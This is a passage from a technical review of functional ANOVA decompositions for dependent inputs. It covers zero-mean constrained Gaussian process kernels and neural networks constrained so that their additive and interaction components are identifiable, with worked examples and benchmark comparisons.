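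$$f_1 = (\beta_1+\beta_2\rho)\,x_1,\qquad f_2 = (\beta_2+\beta_1\rho)\,x_2,\qquad f_{12} = -\beta_2\rho\,x_1 - \beta_1\rho\,x_2.$$

For $\beta_1=\beta_2=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, the components are $1.5x_1$, $1.5x_2$ and $-0.5(x_1+x_2)$. Their variances add up to 5.25, while $f$ has variance 3.

One way to get a unique split is to treat the inputs as independent and average over each input's own distribution separately. This correctly returns $x_1$ and $x_2$. But the variances of the components generally don't add up to the variance of $f$ over the real inputs, and the averages include combinations of inputs that may never occur, where a fitted model extrapolates.

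Giles Hooker's generalised functional ANOVA, from 2007, uses the joint density $p$ instead. It minimises

$$\int \Big(\sum_S f_S(x_S) - f(x)\Big)^2 p(x)\,dx$$

subject to hierarchical orthogonality, which means that each component must be orthogonal, under $p$, to every function of a strict subset of its inputs. For two inputs this says that $f_z$ and $f_c$ have mean zero and that $\mathbb{E}[f_{zc}\mid z] = \mathbb{E}[f_{zc}\mid c] = 0$. The two main effects may be correlated with each other. For independent inputs, the conditions reduce to the sum-to-zero constraint.

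For $x_1+x_2$ with correlated Gaussian inputs, Hooker's version returns $x_1$ and $x_2$ with no interaction. The product $f = x_1x_2$ is less obvious. If $\rho = 0$ it is a pure interaction, but otherwise

$$f_0 = \rho,\qquad f_1 = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}(x_1^2-1),\qquad f_2 = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}(x_2^2-1),$$

and the interaction is the remainder. At $\rho=0.5$ the main effects are $0.4(x_1^2-1)$ and $0.4(x_2^2-1)$. Each input on its own has the same distribution in both cases, so the dependence alone turns part of the interaction into main effects. The reason is that when $x_1$ is large and the inputs are correlated, $x_2$ tends to be large with the same sign, and $x_1$ alone then predicts part of the product.

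When the two inputs are dependent, proving that the split is unique takes a different argument. The differences between the terms of two allowed splits of the same function satisfy $d_z(z) + d_c(c) + d_{zc}(z,c) = 0$. Since $d_{zc}$ is orthogonal to both other terms, it is orthogonal to itself and must be zero. This leaves $d_z(z) = -d_c(c)$. Unless the inputs are so dependent that a non-constant function of $z$ can equal a function of $c$, both sides are constant, and they are zero because they have mean zero.

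In an ordinary experiment, one input can determine another. Suppose every cell that received one stimulant was at an early stage of its response and every cell that received the other was at a late stage. Then a difference between early and late cells can be assigned to the main effect of stage or to the main effect of stimulant without changing $f$ at any input that occurs. In *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011) prove that a unique decomposition exists if, for every way of dividing the inputs into two groups, the joint density is at least a fixed positive fraction of the product of the two groups' densities. This condition excludes the experiment above, but it is not necessary for uniqueness. Correlated Gaussian inputs violate it, because the ratio of the joint density to the product has no positive lower bound, yet the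 decomposition of $x_1x_2$ above is still unique.

Chastaing and colleagues also extend the Sobol indices by adding covariances. For two inputs,

$$S_z = \frac{\operatorname{Var} f_z + \operatorname{Cov}(f_z,f_c)}{\operatorname{Var} f}.$$

These indices still add up to 1. For $x_1x_2$ with $\rho=0.5$, they are 32 per cent for $x_1$, 32 per cent for $x_2$ and 36 per cent for the interaction. However, they can be negative, which makes them hard to read as shares. For $x_1+0.3x_2$ with $\rho=-0.5$, they are 108 per cent for $x_1$ and $-8$ per cent for $x_2$.

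Until recently the spaces that contain the generalised components had no explicit description for dependent continuous inputs. Ferrere and colleagues found one for inputs in a box whose joint density is bounded above and away from zero. For an interaction they use the functions

$$\frac{\phi_m(z)\,\phi_n(c)}{p(z,c)},$$

where $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ are Legendre polynomials, each of which integrates to zero. Averaging such a function times any $g(z)$ under $p$ cancels the density and leaves $\int \phi_m(z)g(z)\,dz \int\phi_n(c)\,dc = 0$, which is exactly the required orthogonality. They proved that these functions, together with the corresponding ones for main effects and the constant, represent every square-integrable function in a unique and stable way. Finding the components then becomes a matter of estimating coefficients, although the density usually has to be estimated too.

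### Unique and meaningful

A rule can make the components unique without making them mean what an analyst thinks they mean. The strongest argument for this rule is that it makes the interaction zero exactly when the function is additive wherever inputs occur, which can change how one reads an experiment. Lengerich and colleagues reconsidered a study that had found random forests poor at detecting interactions between genetic variants. The study generated its data from formulas with names such as "interaction only", $x_1x_2$, and "synergistic", $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$, for yes/no inputs. Under the rule, the two formulas have equally strong interactions, but the second has main effects three times as strong. The forests had mainly detected interactions between variants with strong main effects, a more favourable result than the study reported.

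Whether a function is additive depends on the scale on which its output is measured. For positive inputs, the product $x_1x_2$ has an interaction, but its logarithm, $\log(x_1x_2) = \log x_1 + \log x_2$, has none. Two biologists can therefore both be right when one models a gene's expression and finds an interaction, while the other models the logarithm of that expression and finds none.

Splitting a function into parts can also mislead analysts who compare groups. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) extends a standard econometric method that divides a difference in average outcomes into a part due to who is in each group and a part due to how the groups turn the same characteristics into outcomes. Suppose two hospitals have the same outcome function, $x_1+x_2$, but the average of $x_1$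 is 0 at the first and 2 at the second. If each component is centered on its hospital's average, the component for $x_1$ is $x_1$ at the first hospital and $x_1-2$ at the second. For the same patient, the component is 2 lower at the second hospital, which looks like a difference in treatment although there is none.

The constants differ by $+2$ in this example, so the errors cancel in the total and only the attribution to individual components is wrong. Quintero and colleagues prove that a decomposition avoids this error if its components do not depend on the input distribution, and they conjecture that every reasonable additive decomposition that does depend on it can produce such errors. Using one common distribution for both hospitals also removes the error, but then the components may not average to zero over either hospital's own patients, and their variances may not add up to the variance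 of the outcome at that hospital.

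## Constraints built into a Gaussian process kernel

The averaging formulas apply the sum-to-zero constraint to a function a model has already learned. With a Gaussian process, one can instead change the kernel before fitting, so that every draw and every posterior mean satisfies the constraint. The fit then returns the components directly, each with an uncertainty.

### Conditioning on a zero integral

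Let $f$ be a Gaussian process with one input, zero mean and kernel $k$, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of the input. The average $S = \int f(t)\,d\mu(t)$ is a limit of weighted sums of values of $f$, so $S$ and any finite list of these values are jointly Gaussian. Their covariances are integrals of the kernel:

$$R(x) = \operatorname{Cov}(f(x), S) = \int k(x,t)\,d\mu(t), \qquad C = \operatorname{Var} S = \iint k(s,t)\,d\mu(s)\,d\mu(t).$$

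Now subtract from $f$ the part that $S$ predicts:

$$g(x) = f(x) - \frac{R(x)}{C}\,S.$$

The covariance of $g(x)$ with $S$ is $R(x) - R(x) = 0$, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The value of $S$ therefore carries no information about $g$. When $S = 0$, $f$ and $g$ are the same function, so $f$ conditioned on $S=0$ has the distribution of $g$. This is again a Gaussian process, with kernel

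$$k_0(x,x') = k(x,x') - \frac{R(x)R(x')}{C}.$$

Integrating $k_0$ over $x'$ gives $R(x) - R(x) = 0$, so the average of a draw has variance zero. Durrande and colleagues derived this kernel under a condition that all bounded kernels satisfy, including the squared exponential and Matérn kernels.

For Brownian motion on $[0,1]$ with a uniform input, all the integrals are easy:

$$R(x) = \int_0^1 \min(x,t)\,dt = x - \frac{x^2}{2}, \qquad C = \int_0^1 \Big(x-\frac{x^2}{2}\Big)dx = \frac13,$$

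$$k_0(x,x') = \min(x,x') - 3\Big(x-\frac{x^2}{2}\Big)\Big(x'-\frac{x'^2}{2}\Big).$$

Requiring the function to average zero reduces the prior variance at $x=1$ from 1 to $1 - 3\cdot\tfrac14 = 0.25$, and at $x=\tfrac12$ from 0.5 to 0.08. The covariance between $f(\tfrac12)$ and $f(1)$ changes from 0.5 to $-0.06$, because a path that ends high must have been low earlier to average zero.

The constraint can shrink a smooth prior much more. Draws from the squared exponential process with $\sigma_f = \ell = 1$ are nearly flat on $[0,1]$, and the constraint removes most of the flat part. The variance drops from 1 to 0.21 at the ends and to 0.003 in the middle. The variance parameter in front of a constrained kernel is therefore a poor measure of the component's size.

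### The removed direction

The same kernel also follows from the geometry of the RKHS. By the reproducing property, the average of any function $h$ in the RKHS is an inner product, $\int h\,d\mu = \langle h, R\rangle_k$. The functions that average to zero are therefore exactly those orthogonal to $R$, and $k_0$ is the kernel of the space they form. Conditioning thus removes the multiples of $R$ rather than the constants, which may not belong to the RKHS.

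Take $h(x) = x$ in the Brownian RKHS, where every function is zero at $x=0$. Subtracting its mean would give $x - \tfrac12$, which is not zero there and so lies outside the space. Projecting out $R$ gives

$$x = \underbrace{\Big(-\frac x2 + \frac{3x^2}{4}\Big)}_{\text{averages to zero}} + \underbrace{\frac32\Big(x - \frac{x^2}{2}\Big)}_{\text{multiple of } R}.$$

The squared RKHS norms of the two parts are 0.25 and 0.75, which sum to 1, the squared norm of $x$. The parts are not orthogonal in $L^2$, since the integral of their product is 0.0125.

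This does not harm the decomposition, because the model discards $R$ and represents the average with a separate constant. Constants and zero-mean functions are orthogonal in $L^2$. For the squared exponential kernel on an interval, sums of the two can still approximate every continuous function to any accuracy, so the prior's support is unchanged.

The constraint also stops a squared exponential interaction from imitating a main effect. To imitate one, the interaction would need a factor that stays close to 1 across the other input, but the constraint makes that factor average to zero, so it must differ from 1 by at least 1 somewhere.

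For a squared exponential kernel and a uniform or Gaussian input, $R$ and $C$ have closed forms. Otherwise, one can replace the integrals with sums over a fixed grid. Durrande and colleagues point out that this still gives a valid kernel, and that its draws average exactly zero over the grid. Drawing new random points for each evaluation would not give a valid kernel, because $k_0(x,x')$ would generally not equal $k_0(x',x)$.

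### Products for interactions

For an interaction of $z$ and $c$, multiply two constrained kernels:

$$k_{zc}\big((z,c),(z',c')\big) = k_0(z,z')\,k_0(c,c').$$

At a fixed $c$, the average of a draw over $z$ has variance $k_0(c,c)\iint k_0(z,z')\,d\mu(z)\,d\mu(z')$, which is zero. The same holds with the inputs exchanged, so the interaction averages to zero over each input separately. Conditioning the product of the unconstrained kernels only on a zero overall average is a much weaker constraint. In the Brownian case, it reduces the variance at $(1,1)$ from 1 to 0.44, whereas the product of constrained kernels gives $0.25^2 \approx 0.06$.

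Durrande and colleagues combine all the components in one kernel,

$$K(x,x') = \prod_{i=1}^d \big(1 + k_0^{(i)}(x_i,x_i')\big) = 1 + \sum_{S\neq\emptyset}\ \prod_{i\in S} k_0^{(i)}(x_i,x_i').$$

Machine-learning researchers had used products of this form since the late 1990s under the name ANOVA kernels, but with ordinary one-dimensional kernels. With the constrained ones, the posterior mean $\sum_j \alpha_j K(x,x_j)$ splits into its ANOVA components term by term:

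$$f_S(x_S) = \sum_{j=1}^n \alpha_j \prod_{i\in S} k_0^{(i)}(x_i, x_{j,i}), \qquad \alpha = (K+s^2I)^{-1}y.$$

All components share the same weights $\alpha$, and an interaction can be calculated without first calculating the main effects. The Sobol indices have a similar closed form.

Durrande and colleagues tested the indices on a product of five factors $(|4x_k-2|+a_k)/(1+a_k)$, each with a corner at $x_k=\tfrac12$, in which two of the inputs had almost no influence. They fitted 50 points without noise and repeated this for 50 choices of points. The table shows the average shares of variance.

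| Component | Exact | $1+\min(x,x')$ | Matérn, order $\tfrac32$ | Squared exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| $x_2$ | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| $x_3$ | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| $x_1,x_2$ | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $x_1,x_3$ | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| $x_2,x_3$ | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

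All three models satisfy the constraint, so each fitted function splits into parts in only one way, but the splits differ between models. The squared exponential model assigns a quarter of the variance to components that involve the two nearly irrelevant inputs. Durrande and colleagues attribute its poor result to the corners, which suit the rougher kernels better. All three models underestimate the largest interaction, so 50 points were probably too few for any of these kernels to learn it.

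### One kernel for additive and interacting genes

The product form ties the weights of the components together. Märtens and colleagues gave each component its own variance:

$$\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_z^2 k_0(z,z') + \sigma_c^2 k_0(c,c') + \sigma_{zc}^2 k_0(z,z')k_0(c,c').$$

The covariate Gaussian process latent variable model uses this kernel to describe many measured features, such as the expression of different genes, as functions of a known covariate $c$ and an unobserved position $z$. Some genes may need an interaction and others only main effects. Trying both options for each of 500 genes would mean comparing $2^{500}$ models. Instead, the model includes every component for every gene, and a prior shrinks the variances of unnecessary components towards zero.

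The fitted model had no interaction on synthetic data with a purely additive structure, and all three components contributed on a second set with a true interaction. Märtens and colleagues then fitted the model to the expression of 500 genes in 770 breast cancers, with survival time as the covariate. *TSPAN1* expression depended only on $z$, and survival shifted the curve of *KRT23* up or down. *LPL* had an interaction, with high expression linked to shorter survival only over part of the range of $z$. The paper presents these genes as illustrations and does not test the biology independently.

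### The orthogonal additive kernel

With many inputs, a separate variance for every component is impractical. Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen (2011), in *Additive Gaussian Processes*, used one variance $\sigma_q^2$ for all interactions of order $q$, with ordinary squared exponential kernels and no constraint. Their kernel adds up every product of $q$ one-dimensional kernels without listing them. For pairs, the sum of all products is

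$$\sum_{i<j} k_i k_j = \tfrac12\Big[\Big(\sum_i k_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i k_i^2\Big],$$

and the Newton–Girard formulas extend this to higher orders. The cost grows with the square of the number of inputs, although the number of products grows exponentially.

On *pumadyn*, a data set about a simulated robot arm with eight inputs, the fitted variances put 99.5 per cent of the weight on the eight-way interaction. A true eight-way interaction would make the function impossible to plot and hard to interpret, but the fit did not establish that there was one. The eight-way term is an ordinary squared exponential kernel in all eight inputs, and it can closely imitate a function of two inputs if the other length-scales are long. Some interaction was needed to fit the data well, since main effects alone gave a squared error of 0.598, against 0.316 for the additive model with interactions and 0.317 for the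 ordinary kernel.

In *Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited*, Lu, Boukouvalas and Hensman (2022) replaced each one-dimensional kernel with its constrained version and called the result the orthogonal additive kernel. They measured importance by the variance of each fitted component rather than by the parameter $\sigma_q^2$. On pumadyn, two main effects and their interaction explained more than 99 per cent of the variance and predicted as well as the full model.

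A synthetic example shows what the constraint does to the fitting itself. Lu and colleagues sampled data from

$$x_1^2 - 2x_2 + \cos(3x_1)\sin(5x_2)$$

with both inputs uniform on $(-1,1)$, and fitted each model from nine starting points. The unconstrained model ended in three different local optima, and in the one they plotted, the interaction had absorbed part of the parabola and the straight line. All nine constrained runs reached the same parameters. The cosine–sine term is itself not quite a pure interaction, because its average over $x_1$ is $0.047\sin(5x_2)$. The constraint moves this small piece into the main effect of $x_2$.

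The constraint reduces predictive performance only slightly. Lu and colleagues compared eight methods on 24 regression and 29 classification data sets, four of which appear below. All competitors except the sparse Gaussian process ran with default software settings, so tuning might improve their results.

| Method | Average error, regression | Average accuracy, classification |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal additive kernel | 0.475 | 87.2% |
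| Sparse Gaussian process | 0.478 | 85.9% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.455 | 87.0% |
| Neural network | 0.445 | 86.3% |

The constrained model's largest test was SUSY, a particle-physics data set with five million rows and eight inputs. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The constrained model, which used only main effects and pairwise interactions, scored 0.865. A neural network scored 0.867, the same kind of network with dropout (a method that randomly switches off units during training) scored 0.856, and boosted trees scored 0.850. Ten of the 36 possible terms captured 96 per cent of the fitted variance. On a data set about bank customers who leave, the constrained model scored 0.856 against 0.853 for boosted trees, and about five terms were enough.

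### Uses of the components after fitting

Even when the components are unique, a model with 20 inputs has more than a million of them. A single Shapley value per input can summarise them by adding up that input's shares of all the components. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025) calculate these sums exactly in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, using a recursion like the one above that takes time proportional to the square of the number of inputs. Because the components are uncertain, each Shapley value has a variance.

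In *Effect Decomposition of Functional-Output Computer Experiments via Orthogonal Additive Gaussian Processes*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the constraint to simulations in which each run returns a curve over a position $t$, as in their case study on controlling the shape of an aircraft fuselage. They impose it separately at each $t$, so the constant becomes a mean curve and the importance of an input can vary along the output. They take the averages over the observed inputs, which avoids assuming a uniform or Gaussian distribution for them.

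Researchers may also want to test whether an interaction exists. Wiecha, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis Testing for Nonlinear and Interactive Effects Using Additive Gaussian Processes*, put a separate variance $\delta$ in front of all the terms they want to test and check whether the data are compatible with $\delta=0$. They centre the kernels so that a main effect is less likely to be mistaken for an interaction. In data from 1,693 census tracts in North Carolina, they found that arsenic in private wells was associated with obesity and that income may modify this association. Rejecting $\delta=0$ doesn't show the shape of the effect, so they plot the selected terms with a separate spline model.

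They also proved that leaving out high-order interactions can make the error shrink faster. If the true function has only main effects and pairwise interactions, and both it and the Matérn prior have smoothness 2.5, the error shrinks like $n^{-0.36}$ for any number of inputs, compared with $n^{-0.17}$ for an ordinary Gaussian process with ten inputs.

### Computing cost

Exact Gaussian process regression on $n$ points takes time proportional to $n^3$ and memory proportional to $n^2$. For SUSY, the kernel matrix alone would fill about 200 terabytes. Lu and colleagues used a sparse approximation, which summarises the data by $M$ representative points and reduces the time to the order of $nM^2$. They needed only 800 points. In theory, the constrained kernel with low-order terms should need fewer representative points than a full squared exponential kernel, and their results on pumadyn were consistent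 with this.

No approximation is necessary when the analyst can choose the inputs. In *Don't Get Your Kroneckers in a Twist*, Højlund, Lykke-Møller and colleagues (2026) place the data on an incomplete grid, where each point differs from a reference point in only a few inputs. With 500 inputs, seven values per input and at most two inputs differing from the reference, the grid has 4,494,001 points, while the complete grid would have $7^{500}$. Because the grid is regular, multiplying by the kernel matrix takes little more computation than reading the data. They fitted ten energy surfaces of molecules, each with 24 inputs and 447,265 points, within hours. This suits simulations, but a biologist can't choose the input values at which cells are observed.

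According to Højlund and colleagues, Ishida and colleagues diagonalise the additive kernel matrix on a complete grid in closed form when the one-dimensional kernels are centred. Each row of a centred kernel matrix sums to zero, so multiplying the matrix by the all-ones matrix, which represents no dependence on that input, gives zero in either order. The two matrices therefore share a set of eigenvectors.

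### Dependent inputs

The product construction averages over each input separately, as if the inputs were independent. Lu and colleagues name this as a limitation of their model. For two standard Gaussian inputs with correlation 0.5, the function $x_1x_2$ averages to zero over each input's own distribution, so the constrained kernel assigns 100 per cent of its variance to the interaction. Under Hooker's generalised decomposition, the interaction's share is 36 per cent. Centring the kernels on observed data does not remove this difference, because the products still do not account for how the inputs vary together.

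One possible remedy uses the explicit functions that Ferrere and colleagues found for dependent inputs. Giving each function an independent Gaussian coefficient, with variances that shrink fast enough, would define a Gaussian process whose draws satisfy Hooker's conditions. Computing the kernel would require the joint density of the inputs, which is hard to estimate when there are many inputs. Ferrere and colleagues themselves estimate the coefficients by least squares.

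Larsen and Alexanderian (2026), in *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models*, score each group of inputs by a kernel measure of its statistical dependence on the output, without splitting the function into parts. The score is zero only if the group and the output are independent. Their proof that adding an input to a group never lowers its score requires every input's RKHS to contain the constant functions. The squared exponential RKHS does not, so they apply the decomposition of Durrande and colleagues and add the constants. The scores rank correlated inputs, but the method produces no curves to plot.

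### Choosing the kernel

Under the constraint, the original kernel still determines how smooth each component is, and the experiment with corners shows how much this can matter. Fitting length-scales and variances to the data can improve the kernel only within its chosen family. Kang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Kernel Learning for Gaussian Process Models with High-Dimensional Input*, instead learn a weighted average of candidate kernels, each of which depends on a few inputs. For $n$ data points, an optimal average needs at most $n+2$ candidates, even when there are infinitely many. Their algorithm adds one kernel at a time and uses the inputs already selected to decide which interactions to consider. This can identify the relevant inputs, but if every candidate is a squared exponential, every term in the average is too, so a sharp corner remains difficult to fit.

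## Constraints imposed on neural networks

The zero-average kernels of the Gaussian process depend on the fact that the random function's values and its integral are jointly Gaussian, which makes conditioning on a zero integral a matter of subtraction. A trained network is a single function with no such distribution, and its average depends nonlinearly on its weights.

For a main effect this hardly matters, because lowering the output bias by the network's average makes the average zero. An interaction is harder. Its average over $c$ is a function of $z$, which no single bias can cancel. Take one hidden unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z+c)$, with both inputs uniform on $[-1,1]$. Its average over $c$ is

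$$\tfrac12\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{ReLU}(z+c)\,dc = \tfrac14(z+1)^2.$$

The same holds when the inputs are swapped. Each main effect accounts for 40 per cent of the unit's variance, and the pure interaction for only 20 per cent. An interaction network therefore starts out with units that are mostly main effects. Removing those main effects exactly requires a quadratic function, which no ReLU network can represent.

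Some ReLU networks satisfy the constraint exactly. For example, the function $|z+c|-|z-c|$ changes sign when either input does, so it averages to zero over each input. However, representing it requires four units with exactly matching weights. In general, the average of each unit has points where its curvature jumps, and the jumps of different units have to cancel. There is no evident reason for gradient training to produce such weights, so an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer can be expected to satisfy the constraint only approximately. An engineer can push the network towards the constraint during training, build it from units that satisfy the constraint automatically, or train it without the constraint and correct the components afterwards.

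### Training towards a zero average

Märtens and Yau add terms to the training loss $L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. For a component of one input with integral $I = \int f(x)\,dx$, their objective is

$$L(\theta) + \lambda I + \rho I^2.$$

The penalty strength $\rho$ is fixed, while the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ changes during training. Gradient descent on $\theta$ lowers the objective and gradient ascent on $\lambda$ raises it, so $\lambda$ grows as long as the integral is positive. Gradient descent on $\lambda$ would fail because it would drive $\lambda I$ towards minus infinity.

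A toy problem shows why both terms are needed. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(I-1)^2$, so that without a constraint the integral would settle at 1. With only the squared penalty, the minimum is at $I = 1/(1+2\rho)$. That is 0.048 for $\rho = 10$, and no finite $\rho$ makes it zero. With only the multiplier, training in small steps follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = 1 - I - \lambda, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = I.$$

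The only equilibrium is $I=0$, $\lambda=1$, which satisfies the constraint exactly. But when the integral first reaches zero, the multiplier has already grown to 1.30, so the integral overshoots to $-0.16$ and then oscillates with shrinking amplitude. Adding the squared penalty with $\rho=\tfrac12$ removes the oscillation, and the integral decays as $e^{-t}$.

Real decompositions are less damped than the toy example because moving part of a main effect from the interaction network to the main-effect network hardly changes the loss. If the loss were completely flat, the multiplier alone would make the integral oscillate forever. The weak damping may explain why the oscillations were so visible when Märtens and Yau tracked the integrals of a two-input network over 100,000 training steps. With the penalty alone, the integrals did not reach zero. With the multiplier alone, they oscillated and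 converged slowly. With both, they reached approximately zero much sooner, and increasing $\rho$ during training made convergence faster still.

An interaction has to satisfy one condition for every value of $z$ and another for every value of $c$. Let $A(z) = \int f_{zc}(z,c)\,dc$ and $B(c) = \int f_{zc}(z,c)\,dz$. The multipliers become functions, and the extra terms are

$$\int \lambda_1(z)A(z)\,dz + \int\lambda_2(c)B(c)\,dc + \rho\int A(z)^2\,dz + \rho\int B(c)^2\,dc.$$

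A computer stores each multiplier function as a list of its values on a grid. The list can get long when the model has many outputs. With 7,500 genes and 20 grid values of $z$, for example, $\lambda_1$ alone has 150,000 entries.

Märtens and Yau estimate the integrals either on a grid or with random points. If we average $f$ over $m$ random points, the expected square of that average is the square of the true average plus $\operatorname{Var}(f)/m$, so penalizing the square also shrinks the component itself. After training, they evaluate the integrals again and check that each lies within a chosen tolerance. The extra terms add no computation at prediction time.

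### Three tests of the trained constraint

In all three tests, the model inferred $z$, which was not in the data, together with the components. The model also had a switch for each component of each output, with a prior probability of 0.1 of being on, so that it could drop unneeded components from each output.

The synthetic test had 25 outputs in five groups, including curves in $z$ alone (such as $\cos z$), sums of two straight lines, and pure interactions (such as $\tanh(z)\,c$). In the last group, $0.1\tanh z + 0.2\tanh c + w\sin(z)\,c$, the interaction's true share of the variance rises from 55 per cent at $w=0.2$ to 97 per cent at $w=1$. The constrained networks recovered these shares, but the unconstrained networks did not. A linear model also failed because it could not represent the curves.

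The second test used CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. The covariates were gender, smiling, glasses and beard, and each had a main effect and an interaction with $z$ at every pixel. The model left out interactions between the covariates. Märtens and Yau removed all smiling men from the training data and then measured how well the model predicted photographs of them. The average log-likelihood, where higher is better, was $-2497 \pm 319$ for the decomposed model and $-3181 \pm 630$ for an ordinary network of the same kind.

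This gain comes from the additive structure of the decomposed model, which adds the effect of smiling, learned mostly from women, to the effect of being male. The constraint only determines how the model divides its prediction among the components, so an unconstrained model with the same components could extrapolate in the same way. The additive structure would make predictions worse if men and women smiled in different ways.

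The third test modelled 7,500 genes in 820 mouse immune cells, which biologists had exposed to one of two stimulants and measured 1, 2, 4 or 6 hours later. The inferred $z$ correlated with the measurement time. An earlier linear analysis had found interactions for *Tnf*, *Rasgefb1* and *Tnfaip3*. These genes also showed strong interactions here, and the curves were nearly straight although the model allowed bends. The true decomposition is unknown, so this test can only check consistency. The 50 genes with the largest stimulant effects separated the cells by stimulant in a two-dimensional map, but this check was partly circular because the genes were selected for those effects.

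With only two stimulants, weighted equally, the constraint requires the interaction for one to be the negative of the interaction for the other. A single network $g(z)$, with a plus sign for one stimulant and a minus sign for the other, would satisfy this without a multiplier.

### Neural additive models

Neural additive models, published by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues in 2021, use one network for each input and add up the outputs. An extended version adds one network for each pair of inputs. Neural basis models need less computation because all the components share a set of networks, and each component is its own weighted sum of their outputs. Neither neural additive models nor neural basis models impose the sum-to-zero constraint on the components.

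When Park and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise networks to California house prices, some main effects came out as flat lines, which they attribute partly to the pairwise networks absorbing those effects. The 2025 paper *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* also points out that training the same model from different initial weights can lead to different explanations.

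### Units that average to zero

Park and colleagues build the constraint into each hidden unit. Let $\sigma$ be the sigmoid, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which rises from 0 to 1, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of the input. Their unit is

$$\phi(x) = 1-\sigma\Big(\frac{x-b}{\gamma}\Big) + c(b,\gamma)\,\sigma\Big(\frac{x-b}{\gamma}\Big),\qquad c(b,\gamma) = -\frac{1-\eta}{\eta},\qquad \eta = \int\sigma\Big(\frac{x-b}{\gamma}\Big)d\mu(x).$$

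The unit steps from 1 on the left to $c$ on the right at $x=b$, and $\gamma$ sets the width of the step. Its average is $(1-\eta) + c\,\eta = 0$ for every $b$ and $\gamma>0$. If the input is uniform on $[-1,1]$, a step at $b=0$ gives $\eta=\tfrac12$, $c=-1$ and $\phi(x) = -\tanh(x/2\gamma)$. A nearly vertical step at $b=0.8$ has a tenth of the inputs to its right, so $c$ is about $-9$.

A main effect is a weighted sum of such units. An interaction is a weighted sum of products,

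$$f_{12}(x_1,x_2) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,\phi_{k,1}(x_1)\,\phi_{k,2}(x_2),$$

and the average over either input is zero because one factor averages to zero. This is the same idea as multiplying constrained kernels, except that training also moves the steps. Ordinary gradient descent works without multipliers, because every setting of the parameters satisfies the constraint. Park and colleagues call the model a tensor product neural network.

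The constraint does not prevent the network from approximating any suitable function. A staircase with $K$ levels and an average of zero is a sum of $K-1$ single steps. Centring each step changes the sum only by a constant, and that constant is zero because both sides average to zero. Building on this idea, Park and colleagues proved that if a component $g$ of $q$ inputs satisfies the constraint and its slope is bounded, some network with $K$ units satisfies

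$$\max_{x}\,|g(x)-f(x)| < \frac{C\,q}{K^{1/q}+1}.$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on $K$, and the input densities must be bounded above and away from zero. For large $K$, halving this bound requires about twice as many units for a main effect, four times as many for a pair of inputs and eight times as many for three inputs.

A tensor product network has one hidden layer, and each factor depends on a single input, so a unit cannot place its step along a diagonal such as $z+c=0$. A diagonal edge needs many products. But the model is small. For the eight inputs of the California data, a tensor product network with 100 units per component has about 16,400 weights and biases, while the pairwise neural additive model with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units has about 232,000.

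### Stability and finding the right components

Park and colleagues calculated the stability scores given earlier by fitting the same model to ten random training samples. For each component, they divided the sum of the ten estimates' squared deviations from their mean by the sum of their squares. The result is 0 if all ten agree and 1 if they average to zero. With pairwise interactions, the tensor product network scored 0.026 on a letter-recognition data set, compared with 0.075 for the neural additive model and 0.081 for the neural basis model. The scores were closer on wine quality, at 0.049, 0.087 and 0.065 in the same order.

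These networks differ in more than the constraint, so a better test removes only the constraint. When Park and colleagues let both ends of each step vary freely, the pairwise model's stability score, which is higher for less stable models, rose by 69 per cent on California house prices and by 30 per cent on wine quality. The constraint therefore helps stability. The score also rose with main effects alone, by 50 and 155 per cent respectively, probably because it counts a shift by a constant as instability.

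They also tested whether real components, meaning those in the true function, can be identified by their fitted size. Their first synthetic function is the sum of linear terms in $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, a quadratic term in $x_3$, and the interaction term $10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)$. They drew the inputs uniformly from $[0,1]$ and generated 15,000 noisy data points. They ranked the fitted components by average absolute size. The selection score in the table is the probability that a real component ranks above one that is not real, so guessing gives 0.5. Prediction error is the root mean squared error.

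| | Tensor product network | Neural additive model | Neural basis model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection score, function 1 | 1.000 | 0.330 | 0.522 |
| Selection score, function 2 | 0.943 | 0.311 | 0.481 |
| Selection score, function 3 | 0.956 | 0.381 | 0.477 |
| Prediction error, function 1 | 3.483 | 3.474 | 3.511 |
| Prediction error, function 2 | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| Prediction error, function 3 | 0.161 | 0.183 | 0.137 |

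On the first function, all three models predict almost equally well, but the unconstrained ones identify its parts no better than chance. Some of this failure may come from constants, because an unconstrained network can give an irrelevant component a large constant value, which counts towards that component's size. Centring the components before ranking them would have shown how much of the failure came from constants.

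The constraint did not reduce accuracy on real data. Across nine data sets, the pairwise tensor product network had an average rank of 3.11 among ten models, level with boosted trees and ahead of an ordinary deep network, which averaged 4.33.

The choice of activation still matters. With ReLU in place of the sigmoid, the stability score on a data set about abalone doubled from 0.008 to 0.016, and prediction was slightly worse. Park and colleagues attribute this to unusual inputs, since a sigmoid levels off and a ReLU does not. A spline model, which continues in a straight line outside its training range, made a large error on one such input. For a Californian district with an average occupancy of 1,243 people per household, it predicted a price of about $-10$, while the true value was 1.3.

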